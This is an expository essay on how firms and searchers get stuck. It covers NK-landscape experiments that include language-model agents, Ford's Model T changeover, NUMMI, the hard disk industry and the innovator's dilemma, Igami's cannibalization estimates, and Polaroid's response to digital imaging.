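Albert and Billinger also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, play the alien game 69 times at each level of complexity. About 20 percent of these agents were still searching at the end, a share similar to that of the human players. But the agents searched more locally, changing an average of 1.31 symbols compared with 2.36 for people, and they differed less from one another. Their behavior was closer to the strict local search that leads to dead ends, although GPT-4o is too old to be a good guide to current systems.

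Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested five newer models on a landscape with noisy measurements. Each design was a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, and K was 1. Only the top 7 percent of designs worked. Agents started from a design worth 6.87, and the best design was worth 8.76. They had 60 measurements to divide between testing new designs and re-testing ones that looked promising. Karim and Keon compared them with a simple script that re-tested its current best design and otherwise tried untested designs one letter away from it.

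| Searcher | Share of measurements spent on re-tests | True value of final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 |
| Simple script | 24% | 7.87 |

All five models improved on the starting design but did worse than the script. The script had an advantage because Karim and Keon set its number of re-tests after seeing which setting worked best. On one of two landscapes based on real protein data, GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than the script, though the lead was uncertain.

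Opus, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek re-tested so much because they ran short of new designs worth trying. Giving them a summary of their past readings or an explanation of how the landscape worked hardly reduced the re-testing, but giving them a list of ten untried designs cut it sharply. Ruggedness does not explain these results, because K was only 1 and the landscape was fairly easy to search. The models had mostly stopped looking while improvements were still available.

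Language models can also write the search program instead of choosing each design themselves. In *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026), a model received a table, based on 300 earlier searches, of how often jumps of each size had improved designs at each level of fitness. The size of a jump is the number of settings changed at once. From the table, the model wrote a program that predicted the effect of each jump size. On 15 landscapes with 50 decisions and K = 2, a search that used these predictions achieved the highest average result of the methods compared. A search can therefore combine local steps with long jumps, choosing the size of each step according to how well the current design performs.

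### Objections to the model

The contributions in an NK landscape are random, while real problems have structure that a searcher can learn. Karim and Keon's protein data show some of this structure. An average of 46 percent of a working design's neighbors also worked for one protein and 38 percent for the other, compared with 26 percent on their NK landscape. Good designs can cluster like this and still form several separate peaks. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) maps the algorithms that language models produced for six design tasks and finds highly rugged landscapes with many peaks. The good algorithms formed dense clusters in some tasks and were scattered in others.

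People can use such structure. *Searching far away from the lamp-post* reports an experiment in which participants searched a landscape with regular patterns. They made local changes and random jumps, but as they gathered information, they also began to make moves based on a model of the problem. The standard NK model therefore probably overstates how stuck a thoughtful firm would be, at least where past results help predict how untried designs will perform.

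The standard landscape is also fixed and the same for every firm. Levinthal and Warglien point out that real actors change the landscape for one another, so a rival's move can turn a peak into a slope. *Pseudo-NK* (2008) argues that the model has severe shortcomings outside biology and proposes a more flexible replacement.

Dead ends may be a small share of designs when a firm has many options, because a design is a dead end only if every option is worse. With K = N − 1, a quarter of designs are peaks when N is 3, but only about 1 percent when N is 100. A firm that keeps climbing will still stop at a peak, though, and there are far more peaks in total. New options help more once a firm is stuck. If a firm is at a peak with ten neighbors and someone invents 11 more changes it could make, with results unrelated to those of the existing ones, there is a 50 percent chance that at least one beats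 its current design.

Whether a design is a dead end also depends on what counts as a single change. If the furniture maker could buy a complete mass-production system, including the machines and chain-store contracts, it could go from 000 to 111 in one step. An organization that can change many things together has fewer local peaks than it would if it could change only one thing at a time.

Researchers have seldom measured K in real firms, so they usually have to infer whether a firm's decisions are interdependent enough to trap it. They can look in the firm's history for cases where one change forced many others, as happened with Ford's interlocking production system. To show that the firm was trapped, they also need evidence that a better design was available and that the firm could not have reached it through a series of profitable steps.

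## Ford and the Model T

Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 and sold more than 15 million before ending production in 1927. The car became far cheaper over those years, but replacing it forced the company to close its factories for months. In *Limits of the Learning Curve* (1974), the management scholars William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne argued that the lower price and the shutdown had the same cause.

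### How Ford made one car cheaper

When Ford was starting out, nearly half the cars sold in America cost between $2,275 and $4,775 (American Heritage, *Citizen Ford*, 2026). The Model T cost about $950 in 1908. By 1924 Ford was making 2 million a year at $300 each (The Geography of Transport Systems, *Cost and Production of Ford Vehicles, 1908-1924*). In 1922, 47 percent of all cars in the United States were Model Ts (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, *The Model T*, 2025).

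Abernathy and Wayne plotted the Model T's inflation-adjusted price against the total number built so far. From 1909 to 1923 the price followed an "85 percent" learning curve, meaning that it fell to 85 percent of its previous level each time total output doubled. A lower percentage means faster improvement. In the formula for aircraft costs given earlier, 85 percent corresponds to a = 0.23.

A rough calculation supports this slope. Going from 10,000 cars to 10 million takes about ten doublings, and 0.85<sup>10</sup> is about 0.2, so the curve predicts an 80 percent fall in price. The price fell only 68 percent, from $950 to $300, but consumer prices nearly doubled between 1908 and 1924, so the real fall was about 83 percent. Ford was also building bigger factories and buying better machines, so the curve does not show that practice alone lowered the price.

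Much of the saving came from dividing the work into small steps. One skilled worker used to build a whole magneto, the device that supplied the engine's spark, in about 20 minutes. In 1913 Ford split the job among 29 workers, which cut the labour per magneto to 13 minutes. According to American Heritage, the moving assembly line then cut the labour needed to assemble a chassis from 728 minutes to 93. In *Rethinking the assembly line*, Wilson and McKinlay (2010) used more detailed records than earlier historians had and found that Ford exploited the line intensively to keep raising productivity.

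Ford's engineers also designed machines for this one car. The Henry Ford (2020), a museum in Dearborn, Michigan, owns a milling machine from the company's Highland Park plant. It is 21 feet long and could shape the undersides and bearing holders of 15 Model T engine blocks in one batch, with semi-skilled workers loading and unloading it. Ford also bought mines and forests, and made its own iron, steel and glass at its River Rouge complex. Each of these investments made sense for a company that expected to keep making millions of the same car.

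### Losing the market to General Motors

Ford's share of new American car sales fell from about 55 percent in 1921 to about 40 percent in 1925, while General Motors' share rose from about 13 percent to 20 percent. General Motors offered cars at a range of prices and updated them often. Buyers increasingly wanted closed cars, which kept out the weather but were too heavy for the Model T's light chassis and small engine. A buyer who only wanted cheap transport could get a used Model T for less than a new one.

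When the Model T launched, its electrical system, transmission and brakes were already obsolete or soon would be, and the production methods of 1913 and 1914 then made fundamental changes extremely difficult, according to Invention & Technology's *Unplanned Obsolescence*. Ford's engineers could still make smaller changes, and in the mid-1920s they restyled the car and offered electric starters and a choice of paint. But it still could not compete with more comfortable Chevrolets and Dodges, according to Google Arts & Culture. This resembles search on a rugged landscape, where interdependent parts leave a firm with only small improvements to make.

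### The changeover to the Model A

Ford stopped making the Model T in May 1927 and replaced it with the Model A. Accounts differ on how long the shutdown lasted. Ford gives three months in its company history, the caption to The Henry Ford's photograph *Ford Model A Tudor on Assembly Line, Ford Rouge Plant, Dearborn, Michigan* gives six, and Abernathy and Wayne give nearly a year. The photograph shows Model As on the line on October 21, about five months after the last Model T. Output did not recover until well into 1928, which may explain the longest figure.

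According to Abernathy and Wayne, Ford lost $200 million, laid off 60,000 workers in Detroit, replaced 15,000 machine tools and rebuilt another 25,000. WardsAuto reports estimates of $100 million to $250 million, plus $1 million a day in lost sales, and notes that Chevrolet outsold Ford for the first time. These estimates include the cost of moving production from Highland Park to River Rouge, so they overstate the cost of changing the design alone.

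Ford received 500,000 orders for the new Model A in two weeks and sold nearly five million in four years. The company could still design a car people wanted, but it had waited a long time to do so and paid heavily for the change.

### The productivity dilemma

Abernathy developed the argument in his 1978 book, *The Productivity Dilemma*. The dilemma is that investments that lower the cost of making one design also raise the cost of changing it. A worker can adjust a general-purpose milling machine to shape a new engine block. But a machine built to hold 15 Model T blocks may need to be rebuilt or replaced, and so may the machines before and after it on the line.

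Suppose that specialized machinery saves $20 per car but adds $100 million to the cost of each redesign. The machinery pays for itself if the firm sells more than 5 million cars between redesigns. At 2 million a year, that takes two and a half years. If customers start to expect a new model every year, the firm saves only $40 million between redesigns and would do better with flexible machines.

At these invented figures, Ford would have saved $300 million on 15 million Model Ts, three times the added cost of one changeover. The losses of 1927 therefore do not prove that specialization was a mistake. Those losses, and any sales Ford lost by delaying the change, have to be weighed against nearly two decades of savings.

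Managers facing the productivity dilemma, unlike those in a competency trap, may judge the alternative correctly and still put off the change because they would have to scrap working machinery. Both problems can occur together, since workers also need time to learn a new design.

### How much was Henry Ford's fault?

Many historians blame Henry Ford more than his machines. According to Google Arts & Culture, almost everyone at the company could see by the mid-1920s that the Model T's time had passed, but Ford still believed it was all the car anyone would need. In January 1926 Ernest Kanzler, a senior executive, sent him a memorandum urging a new model, and Ford dismissed him later that year. Ford then stopped Model T production before the engineers had finished designing the Model A, which was part of the reason the factories stood idle.

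Chevrolet showed that a carmaker could produce in large numbers and still change quickly. The historian David Hounshell describes in *From the American System to Mass Production* (1984) how William Knudsen, who had left Ford in 1921, built up Chevrolet's production with more general-purpose machine tools. In late 1928, Chevrolet took about three weeks to switch from a four-cylinder engine to a six-cylinder one. It was by then making around a million cars a year. The comparison with Ford is imperfect because Chevrolet did not replace its whole car or move to a new factory.

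The production argument also explains Ford's later decline poorly. According to a company report cited in Hounshell's *Assets, Organizations, Strategies, and Traditions* (1999), Ford's market share was about 42 percent in 1930, after the changeover, and did not fall below 20 percent until 1941. Ford had replaced the Model T equipment long before these losses, so that equipment cannot easily explain them. Hounshell describes poor accounting and senior managers fighting for control. Ford also reported that its plant wore out faster than the company replaced it in five of the ten years before 1947.

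Some of the preference for large-scale production outlasted Henry Ford, who died in 1947. On November 4, 1949, the company's Executive Committee unanimously approved two new engine plants, so that each car division could run its own, as divisions did at General Motors. Less than a month later, it chose instead to build a single plant in Cleveland with roughly the combined output of both. Hounshell notes that the minutes contain almost nothing about how the committee reached this decision. The committee may have acted partly out of habit, but it may also have thought one large plant was the better investment.

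If Henry Ford was mainly to blame, specialized machinery explains why changing was expensive but not why the company waited so long. Success may still have contributed to the delay, because the Model T's sales had given Ford good reason to trust his judgment. His ownership of the company also meant no one could overrule him. In Rodan's version of March's simulation, an organization in a changing world learned less when it relied more on people's past records. But another founder with the same record might have listened to Kanzler, and a single case cannot show how common Ford's reaction is.

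### From new products to better processes

Abernathy and James Utterback, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in the 1970s that many industries follow a similar path. They studied each product line together with its production process, because changing one often requires changing the other.

At first, firms do not know what customers will want, so they try many products. They rely on skilled workers and general-purpose machines, so changing a product costs little. Early American carmakers sold steam, electric and petrol cars, and Ford built engines with two, four and six cylinders before the Model T.

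Eventually most firms and customers settle on a dominant design, a combination of features they come to regard as standard. Firms then compete more on price and shift their innovation from the product to the process of making it, buying specialized equipment and dividing the work into smaller tasks. In the last stage, product and process fit together so closely that even a modest change is expensive, and both kinds of innovation slow down.

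The Model T fits the early part of this sequence well but the end less well. The industry eventually settled on a closed car with a steel body, which became standard only in the 1920s. Ford had specialized in an open car while the industry's product was still changing. Managers in 1914 could not easily have known this, because a dominant design is usually clear only in hindsight. That also makes the theory hard to test, since a researcher can always say that a design that later changed was never dominant.

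### Testing the idea with patents

Mary Benner and Michael Tushman tested a related claim in *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002). Process management means documenting how work is done, measuring the results and removing variation. Benner and Tushman expected it to encourage small improvements at the expense of exploration, because unusual ideas add variation.

They followed firms in the paint and photography industries for 20 years. To measure process management, they counted each firm's certifications under ISO 9000, a set of international standards that require a firm to document its procedures and show an auditor that it follows them. To measure innovation, they looked at which earlier patents each new patent cited. A patent counted as exploitation if it mostly cited the firm's own patents or ones the firm had cited before, and as exploration if it mostly cited patents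 new to the firm.

In both industries, firms with more process management produced more exploitative patents, both in number and as a share of their total. Benner and Tushman concluded that exploitation crowds out exploration, but exploitation's share can rise without any drop in exploration. For example, a firm that goes from 10 patents of each kind to 20 exploitative and 10 exploratory ones raises exploitation's share from 50 to 67 percent.

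Firms also choose when to seek certification. A firm that already plans to concentrate on its existing products has more reason to standardize, so certification may partly result from that plan. Following the same firms over time rules out some explanations based on lasting differences between firms, but it does not rule out this one.

Benner's follow-up, *Dynamic or static capabilities?* (2009), examined new products instead of patents. During a decade when photography moved from film to digital, firms with more process management responded less to the change, and the effect was greater for incumbents. This is closer to Ford's problem, because the market had changed and the firms needed different products. It also suggests that documented routines can slow a firm down even if it has no specialized machinery. As a remedy, Benner and Tushman propose keeping exploratory work in separate units,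 away from process management.

Process management may also bring less benefit as it spreads. Knowledge at Wharton points out that a firm gains little long-term advantage from practices its competitors have also adopted, and so needs other advantages, such as new products.

### Toyota and the NUMMI plant

The most direct challenge to the productivity dilemma comes from New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI, a car factory in Fremont, California, that Toyota and General Motors opened as a joint venture in 1984. General Motors had closed the plant two years earlier. Toyota ran it with its own methods, and most of the first workers had worked there under General Motors.

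In *Flexibility Versus Efficiency?* (1999), Paul Adler, Barbara Goldoftas and David Levine examined how NUMMI changed from one model to the next. Much organization theory holds that efficiency requires standard procedures and that these make an organization inflexible. NUMMI had highly standardized work, yet it was both very efficient and good at changing models. Adler and his co-authors identified four practices that helped:

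- Workers and managers followed routines for changing other routines. A team wrote down every step of a job, tested suggested improvements, and rewrote the standard when one worked.
- Assembly workers and suppliers looked for improvements as part of their ordinary jobs.
- Workers switched between production and improvement at different times, for example by leaving the line for a meeting about a recurring defect.
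- Some people worked on the next model while the rest kept making the current one. A pilot team that included assembly workers tried out the new jobs and helped to write the instructions.

A factory using these methods begins preparing for the next model long before production of the current one ends, whereas Ford had to finish designing the Model A after its production lines had stopped. The people who know the current process best also help plan the new one. Standard procedures make this easier, because a team can tell whether a change helped only if everyone did the job the same way beforehand.

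NUMMI is therefore a counterexample to the claim that efficiency always makes change more expensive. Specialized machinery still costs money to replace, but a firm can reduce that cost through the equipment it buys and how it trains its workers. NUMMI also suggests that Benner and Tushman's results need qualifying, because the effect of documented routines may depend on how readily people revise them.

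The methods were hard to transfer, and General Motors was slow to reproduce them in its other plants. Adler and his co-authors stress that the methods depended on training, trust and leadership. In 1993 safety regulators cited NUMMI for paying too little attention to physical strain on workers while it introduced a new model. Managers reviewed what had gone wrong and gave the problem more attention in the next launch, in 1995.

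NUMMI's model changes were also fairly modest. Each replaced one petrol vehicle with another for much the same customers, and the plant's existing skills remained useful. Good routines for changing models do not help managers decide when to abandon the kind of product they make, especially if their best customers still want it.

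## The hard disk industry and the innovator's dilemma

Hard disk makers often lost their markets while giving their best customers what they asked for, whereas Ford kept making the Model T after many of its customers wanted something else. Clayton Christensen developed his account of the innovator's dilemma by studying the hard disk industry. The economist Mitsuru Igami later used the same industry to test another explanation, that established firms delay new products to protect their existing sales.

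A hard disk drive stores data on spinning magnetic disks. The first one, which IBM built in the 1950s, was the size of a large refrigerator and held 5 megabytes. *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997) studies the industry because its companies rose and fell unusually fast. Of the 17 firms that made drives in 1976, all except IBM had failed or been acquired by 1995. Another 129 firms had entered the industry by then, and 109 of those had also failed.

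The industry as a whole kept improving. The price of a megabyte fell to 53 percent of its previous level each time the total capacity shipped doubled, a much steeper learning curve than the Model T's 85 percent.

### Established firms led the difficult changes

At first Christensen suspected that technology was changing too fast for the leading firms. To check, he collected the specifications of every drive introduced between 1975 and 1994 and identified which firms were first to use each new technology. He found that the leading firms had kept up. IBM and its rivals, for example, each spent more than $100 million developing thin-film heads, which could pack more data onto a disk. About 60 firms entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, but only four used these heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially.

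Thin-film heads were a sustaining innovation, which gives existing customers more of what they already value. A disruptive innovation is at first worse by mainstream customers' standards, but it has qualities, such as small size or low price, that appeal to other customers. It then improves until mainstream customers accept it too, and the firms selling it displace the incumbents.

According to *A Literature Review of Disruptive Innovation Theory* (Konno, 2026), Christensen eventually counted 116 new technologies in the history of the hard disk industry. He classified 111 as sustaining, and established firms led all of them. The other five were disruptive technologies that resulted in smaller drives, and entrants led all of those. However, the contrast rests on only these five disruptive cases.

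### How the drives shrank

Until the mid-1970s, nearly all drives used 14-inch disks and went into mainframe computers. Each smaller size first sold in quantity to makers of a newer, smaller kind of computer.

| Disk size | Introduced | First main use | Response of firms making the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch | 1978–80 | Minicomputers | Two-thirds never made one |
| 5.25-inch | 1980 | Desktop computers | Half never made one |
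| 3.5-inch | 1984 | Portable computers | 35 percent had made one by 1988 |
| 2.5-inch | 1989 | Notebook computers | One of them, Conner, had 95 percent of the market by the end of 1990 |

A comparison from 1981 shows why many established firms held back from making 5.25-inch drives. A typical 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes and cost $3,000, or $50 per megabyte. A typical 5.25-inch drive held only 10 megabytes, cost $200 per megabyte and took five times as long to find data, so minicomputer makers had no reason to want it. But it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21, and its total price of $2,000 was low enough for some desktop computers.

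The established firms had the engineering ability to build the smaller drives, which mostly used standard parts. When these firms did introduce smaller drives, their versions performed about as well as the entrants'. But the firms were typically about two years late, and every maker of 14-inch drives eventually left the industry.

### Why a worse product can catch up

The smaller drives could take over older markets because capacity grew faster than customers' needs. From 1974, the capacity that a typical mainframe buyer wanted grew by 15 percent a year, while the capacity of the average new 14-inch drive grew by 22 percent. If the two had started equal, after ten years the average drive would have held about 80 percent more than the buyer wanted. Christensen called this overshoot. Customers who already have enough capacity have less reason to pay for more, so they may start to choose a drive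 for its size, price or reliability.

Christensen found that the capacity of new 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50 percent a year, while minicomputer users' needs grew by about 25 percent. At these rates, drives that start at 10 megabytes take about eight years to catch up with a need that starts at 40 megabytes. The gap widens for the first four years, from 30 megabytes to 47, so a manager who watched only the gap would conclude that the smaller drives were falling further behind.

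### Seagate and the 3.5-inch drive

Seagate Technology entered the industry in 1980 with the 5.25-inch drive, and five years later it faced the same choice, now as an incumbent. By early 1985 its engineers had built working 3.5-inch drives, which its marketing staff showed to customers who made full-sized desktop computers. These customers wanted 40 or 60 megabytes for their next models, but the prototypes offered only 20, at a higher cost per megabyte. The program manager lowered the sales forecast, and Seagate's executives cancelled the project because they expected the same engineering effort to earn more on 5.25-inch drives.

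Conner Peripherals, a new firm with roots in Seagate and another drive maker, began selling 3.5-inch drives in 1987. Its first-year revenue was $113 million, nearly all from Compaq, which used the drives in portable and small desktop computers. Seagate began selling 3.5-inch drives in early 1988, after the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth.

Seagate had tested the product, consulted its customers and invested where it expected the best return. These methods work well for sustaining innovation, because existing customers are the right people to ask. They failed here because most of the future buyers made portable computers, and Seagate had asked desktop makers. Christensen therefore argues that good management itself caused the failure, and describes the leading firms as captives of their customers.

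In later work, Christensen and his colleagues distinguished a firm's resources from its processes and values. A firm can move engineers and money to a new project fairly easily, but its procedures for market research and budgeting still favor large markets that it already understands. An incumbent may also see its average profit margin rise when it gives up its least demanding customers, while an entrant selling cheap products can earn more by moving up to more demanding ones. The incumbent can keep retreating, with each step looking sensible, until it has little market left.

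The 2.5-inch drive helps test whether customers or the technology caused the trouble. It held less than the 3.5-inch drive, but Conner's customers made laptops and wanted smaller drives for their new notebooks. Christensen therefore classifies it as a sustaining innovation. Conner quickly took over the market, and four other makers of 3.5-inch drives had also introduced 2.5-inch models by late 1991. However, an entrant, Prairietek, announced the first 2.5-inch drive and had nearly all of the sales before Conner arrived. That fits poorly with Christensen's claim that established firms led every sustaining innovation.

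The same innovation can be sustaining for one firm and disruptive for another. Dell already sold computers directly to customers by telephone and mail, so selling over the internet extended its existing business. Internet sales threatened Compaq's relations with the shops that sold its computers.

### The replacement effect and pre-emption

Seagate's managers compared developing the 3.5-inch drive with other projects their engineers could work on. They also stood to lose sales of the old drive, a loss that an entrant does not face. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this replacement effect, also called cannibalization, in 1962.

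A second force, which economists call pre-emption, works in the opposite direction. An incumbent that expects a rival to introduce the new product may want to introduce it first to make the market less attractive to that rival.

Suppose one incumbent sells an old drive, and one entrant could join the market. Developing a new drive costs either firm the equivalent of $30 million a year. The invented figures below show each firm's annual profit before that cost.

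| Who makes the new drive | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $60 million | $0 |
| Incumbent only | $80 million | $0 |
| Entrant only | $20 million | $50 million |
| Both | $35 million | $25 million |

Because of the replacement effect, an incumbent with no fear of entry gains less from the new drive than an entrant does. The drive would raise the incumbent's profit by only $20 million, less than the $30 million cost, so the incumbent does better to wait. The entrant would gain $50 million by introducing the drive alone, so it goes ahead.

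Now suppose the incumbent realizes that the entrant is about to act. If the incumbent moves first, the entrant could earn only $25 million by following, so it stays out. The incumbent's choice is therefore between $80 million and $20 million, a difference of $60 million, and it now has more to gain from moving first than the entrant does. But if the entrant moves first, following would raise the incumbent's profit by only $15 million, so it may never make the new drive.

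An incumbent has less reason to innovate pre-emptively when there are many potential entrants, because it cannot keep them all out. So we cannot tell from theory alone whether incumbents will innovate early or late.

Christensen gives cannibalization a smaller role. A smaller drive that opens a new market doesn't have to replace existing sales, and Seagate could have sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers without losing any desktop customers. Instead, it waited until desktop makers wanted them, so the new drives replaced its 5.25-inch drives. Seagate shipped many of them in frames that fitted the space for a 5.25-inch drive. As of 1991, it had sold almost none to makers of portable computers.

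### Measuring what held incumbents back

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) estimates how much each of these forces mattered. A detailed draft (Igami, 2013) describes the method. The data come from the *DISK/TREND Reports*, an annual trade publication on the world's drive makers, and include 1,378 yearly records of individual firms. Across five drive sizes, only about half of the incumbents ever moved to a new size, and those that did moved about two years after the entrants.

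The analysis concentrates on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes competed for use in desktop computers. Igami proceeded in three steps:

1. He used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would switch from the old drive to the new one. This determines how much of its own business an incumbent would lose.
2. He combined these estimates with production costs to calculate each firm's yearly profit, which depended on how many rivals made the old drive, the new one or both.
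3. He built a model in which firms decide what to do each year. An incumbent can leave the industry, wait, or pay to add the new drive. A potential entrant can pay to enter or give up. Firms take account of future profits and of what their rivals are likely to do. He then searched for the development costs that best explained the choices real firms had made.

In the model's units, adding the new drive cost an incumbent 1.99, while entering with it cost a new firm 4.60. There was also clear evidence that incumbents adopted the drive to pre-empt rivals. An incumbent's yearly chance of adopting it rose to 37 percent as demand was about to take off in 1988, then fell to 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were making the drive, and there was little profit left for another.

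Igami then reran the model, removing one force at a time. He measured the gap between entrants and incumbents as the difference between the shares of each group that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Version of the model (2013 draft) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All forces present | 10.32 |
| No cannibalization | 5.27 |
| No pre-emption | 16.45 |
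| Equal development costs for incumbents and entrants | 51.73 |

To remove cannibalization, Igami split each incumbent into two independent firms, one making old drives and the other free to make new ones. This roughly halved the gap. He attributed 51 percent of the gap to cannibalization in the draft and at least 57 percent in the published version. Without pre-emption, incumbents fell further behind, and without their cost advantage, hardly any of them adopted the new drive.

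### What this means for organizational inertia

Igami suggests that much of what researchers had called organizational inertia may really be cannibalization. Many management scholars have used inertia to explain slow incumbents, arguing that habits, hierarchy and bureaucracy make large or old firms hard to change. If inertia had been the main obstacle, Igami should have found that adding the new drive was especially costly for incumbents, but he found that the cost was low. In his model, the sales that incumbents stood to lose are enough to explain their slowness.

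The costs for entrants and incumbents are hard to compare directly because an entrant's cost of 4.60 includes setting up a business. The entrant could recover about 4.00 of this by leaving the industry. On one reading, innovation itself cost entrants only 0.60, so they may have been better at it than incumbents were. The estimates are also net of any advantages, so incumbents may have suffered from bureaucracy but gained more from their experience and sales networks.

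The model also cannot test Christensen's explanation directly. It assumes that all firms correctly predict demand growth, whereas Christensen argues that Seagate's managers misjudged the market for portable computers. If they did, the model would have to attribute the resulting delay to another cause. Cannibalization was probably strongest in the transition Igami chose, because the two drive sizes competed for the same desktop computers. The 8-inch drive would have taken fewer sales from existing products at first, because it went into minicomputers that had been unable to use 14-inch drives.

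Even so, the result suggests that an incumbent may be slow because it has less incentive to improve, even if it is still able to. Unlike a firm in a competency trap, an incumbent that fears cannibalization may have the skills to act and still be right to wait, at least from its shareholders' point of view.

Evidence on experience also counts against a general loss of ability. King and Tucci, in *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches* (2002), followed 174 organizations that made disk drives between 1976 and 1995. They found that experience in earlier markets made firms more likely to enter the next one, and that this experience was worth more to firms that did enter. This fits theories that production and sales skills carry over to new markets, rather than theories that firms become less likely to enter a new market the longer they serve their existing customers. King and Tucci infer that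 managers chose to enter in order to benefit from what their firms had learned.

This is consistent with the finding that about half of incumbents never moved, because King and Tucci compare more experienced drive makers with less experienced ones, while Christensen and Igami compare incumbents with entrants. Experienced firms can be the most likely incumbents to move and still move later than entrants, which have no existing business to lose. But King and Tucci's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that experience with existing customers itself blinds managers to new markets.

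### Which cases count, and when they end

The historian Jill Lepore attacked the theory in *The New Yorker* in 2014, arguing that Christensen had picked cases that suited him and had often ended their stories too early. Seagate is her best example from this industry. It was late with the 3.5-inch drive, but it bought Conner in 1996 and was the largest company in the business by 1997. Christensen himself lists Seagate among the leaders in a later generation of recording heads.

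The industry's later history supports Lepore on this point. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2016) describes how a dozen global drive makers consolidated into three, including Seagate, over about 20 years. Seagate's delay gave Conner an opening, as Christensen says, but a firm can miss a generation and survive. The makers of 14-inch drives are stronger examples of failure because none of them survived in the industry.

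A forecast by Christensen also proved wrong. He and Joseph Bower warned that firms making 2.5-inch drives were ignoring the 1.8-inch drive and that new competitors would displace them. Gary Marks, an executive at Conner, publicly disagreed, and Bower and Christensen replied that he was making the mistake they had described. By 1995 new competitors did control 98 percent of sales of 1.8-inch drives, whose largest early use was in portable heart monitors. But the smaller drive never took over the main market. By 2015 manufacturers had stopped making it, while 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry.

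Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh reported this episode in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), which also examined cases from many other industries. They took 77 examples from two of Christensen's books and asked at least one expert on each whether it had each of four features that the theory describes. They did not mention disruptive innovation until the end of each interview, to avoid influencing the answers.

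| Feature of the theory | Cases in which experts doubted it |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) |
| Improvement had overshot customers' needs | 60 (78%) |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 30 (39%) |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 29 (38%) |

Only seven cases, or 9 percent, including Amazon and the accounting program QuickBooks, had all four features. The experts gave different explanations for other cases. Computer animation replaced hand animation because drawing by hand was too expensive, not because hand-drawn films were better than audiences needed. American law schools could not move far into online teaching because their accreditor limited it.

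The 9 percent figure depends on how strictly one reads the theory. Only 17 cases showed overshoot, but seven of those also had the other three features, so the full pattern is fairly common where overshoot occurs. Overshoot is also a matter of judgment. When asked whether surgery had become better than patients needed, one health care expert asked whether that would mean too little risk of death. Experts may also be wrong about individual cases, although King and Baatartogtokh argue that several errors would not change their main results. In about 62 percent of cases, the experts agreed that incumbents floundered, so the survey casts more doubt on Christensen's explanation than on the fact that established firms often lose.

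Christensen, Michael Raynor and Rory McDonald responded to the theory's critics later in 2015. They argued that people were calling any new threat "disruption", and that many familiar examples did not qualify. Uber, for instance, had begun with ordinary taxi customers, who were neither at the low end of the market nor new to it. They also pointed out that the speed of disruption depends on how fast the technology improves. Disk drives improved quickly, so entrants displaced incumbents within a few years, whereas disruption took decades in steel and discount retailing. Cheap hotel chains have found it hard to move into the luxury market because little technology exists that would let them offer better service at low cost.

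This answers critics who expected quick results, but it makes the theory harder to test. If an incumbent survives, a defender of the theory can say either that the innovation was never disruptive or that the process has not finished.

### Where the theory stands

Konno read 149 works on disruptive innovation, covering research up to the end of 2023, and found that researchers still disagree about what it is. Christensen described its features in several books but never defined it strictly. It is unclear, for example, whether a disruptive product must be cheap. Mobile phones at first had worse sound quality and reliability than landlines and later replaced many of them, but they began as an expensive product for executives. Christensen decided they were not disruptive, because telephone companies found their customers and profits attractive and could adopt the new business without much internal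 resistance.

Researchers also disagree about when a disruption is complete. One critic noted that low-cost airlines had grown quickly but still had less than 20 percent of the market. Christensen replied that the low-cost airline Southwest was worth more on the stock market than the seven largest traditional American airlines combined. With neither the cause nor the outcome clearly defined, researchers have run few statistical tests, and most of the evidence still comes from case studies of single industries.

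Konno concludes that the theory explains past cases better than it predicts new ones. He also argues that the theory should include fear of cannibalization as an essential part of its mechanism. He suspects that Christensen said little about this fear because Christensen wanted to explain failure through rational decisions, and protecting old sales can look irrational. In Igami's model, however, protecting old sales is a rational response to the profits at stake. The two explanations are therefore compatible. Listening to existing customers can lead a firm to underestimate a new market, and the prospect of lost sales can hold the firm back even after it sees the market's potential.

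## Established firms facing a new technology: Polaroid, Kodak, Fujifilm, IBM and Google

Film companies faced a more complete change than disk makers, who were still selling disk drives after they adopted a smaller one. Digital cameras use no film, and film earned these companies most of their profit. Polaroid, Kodak and Fujifilm all saw the change coming and spent heavily to prepare for it. Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in 2001 and Kodak in 2012, while Fujifilm grew larger than it had been at the height of film photography.

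### Polaroid's fixed idea of how to make money

Polaroid made instant cameras, which produce a print in about a minute. It sold the cameras cheaply and earned its profit on the film. *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia* (Tripsas and Gavetti, 2000) traced Polaroid's response to digital imaging and found that the company had technical ability. Polaroid set up an electronic imaging group in 1981, and by 1989 digital work took 42 percent of its research spending. Its engineers had a working prototype of a high-resolution digital camera by 1992, but Polaroid did not sell one until 1996, when it already had many competitors.

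Tripsas and Gavetti trace the delay to senior managers' confidence that the profit in photography came from film and that customers wanted a physical print. A digital camera sold without film fitted neither belief. When its developers projected a gross margin of 38 percent, senior managers compared that with about 70 percent on film and saw little reason to go ahead. They preferred products that combined a digital camera with an instant printer, because these would still use Polaroid's film.

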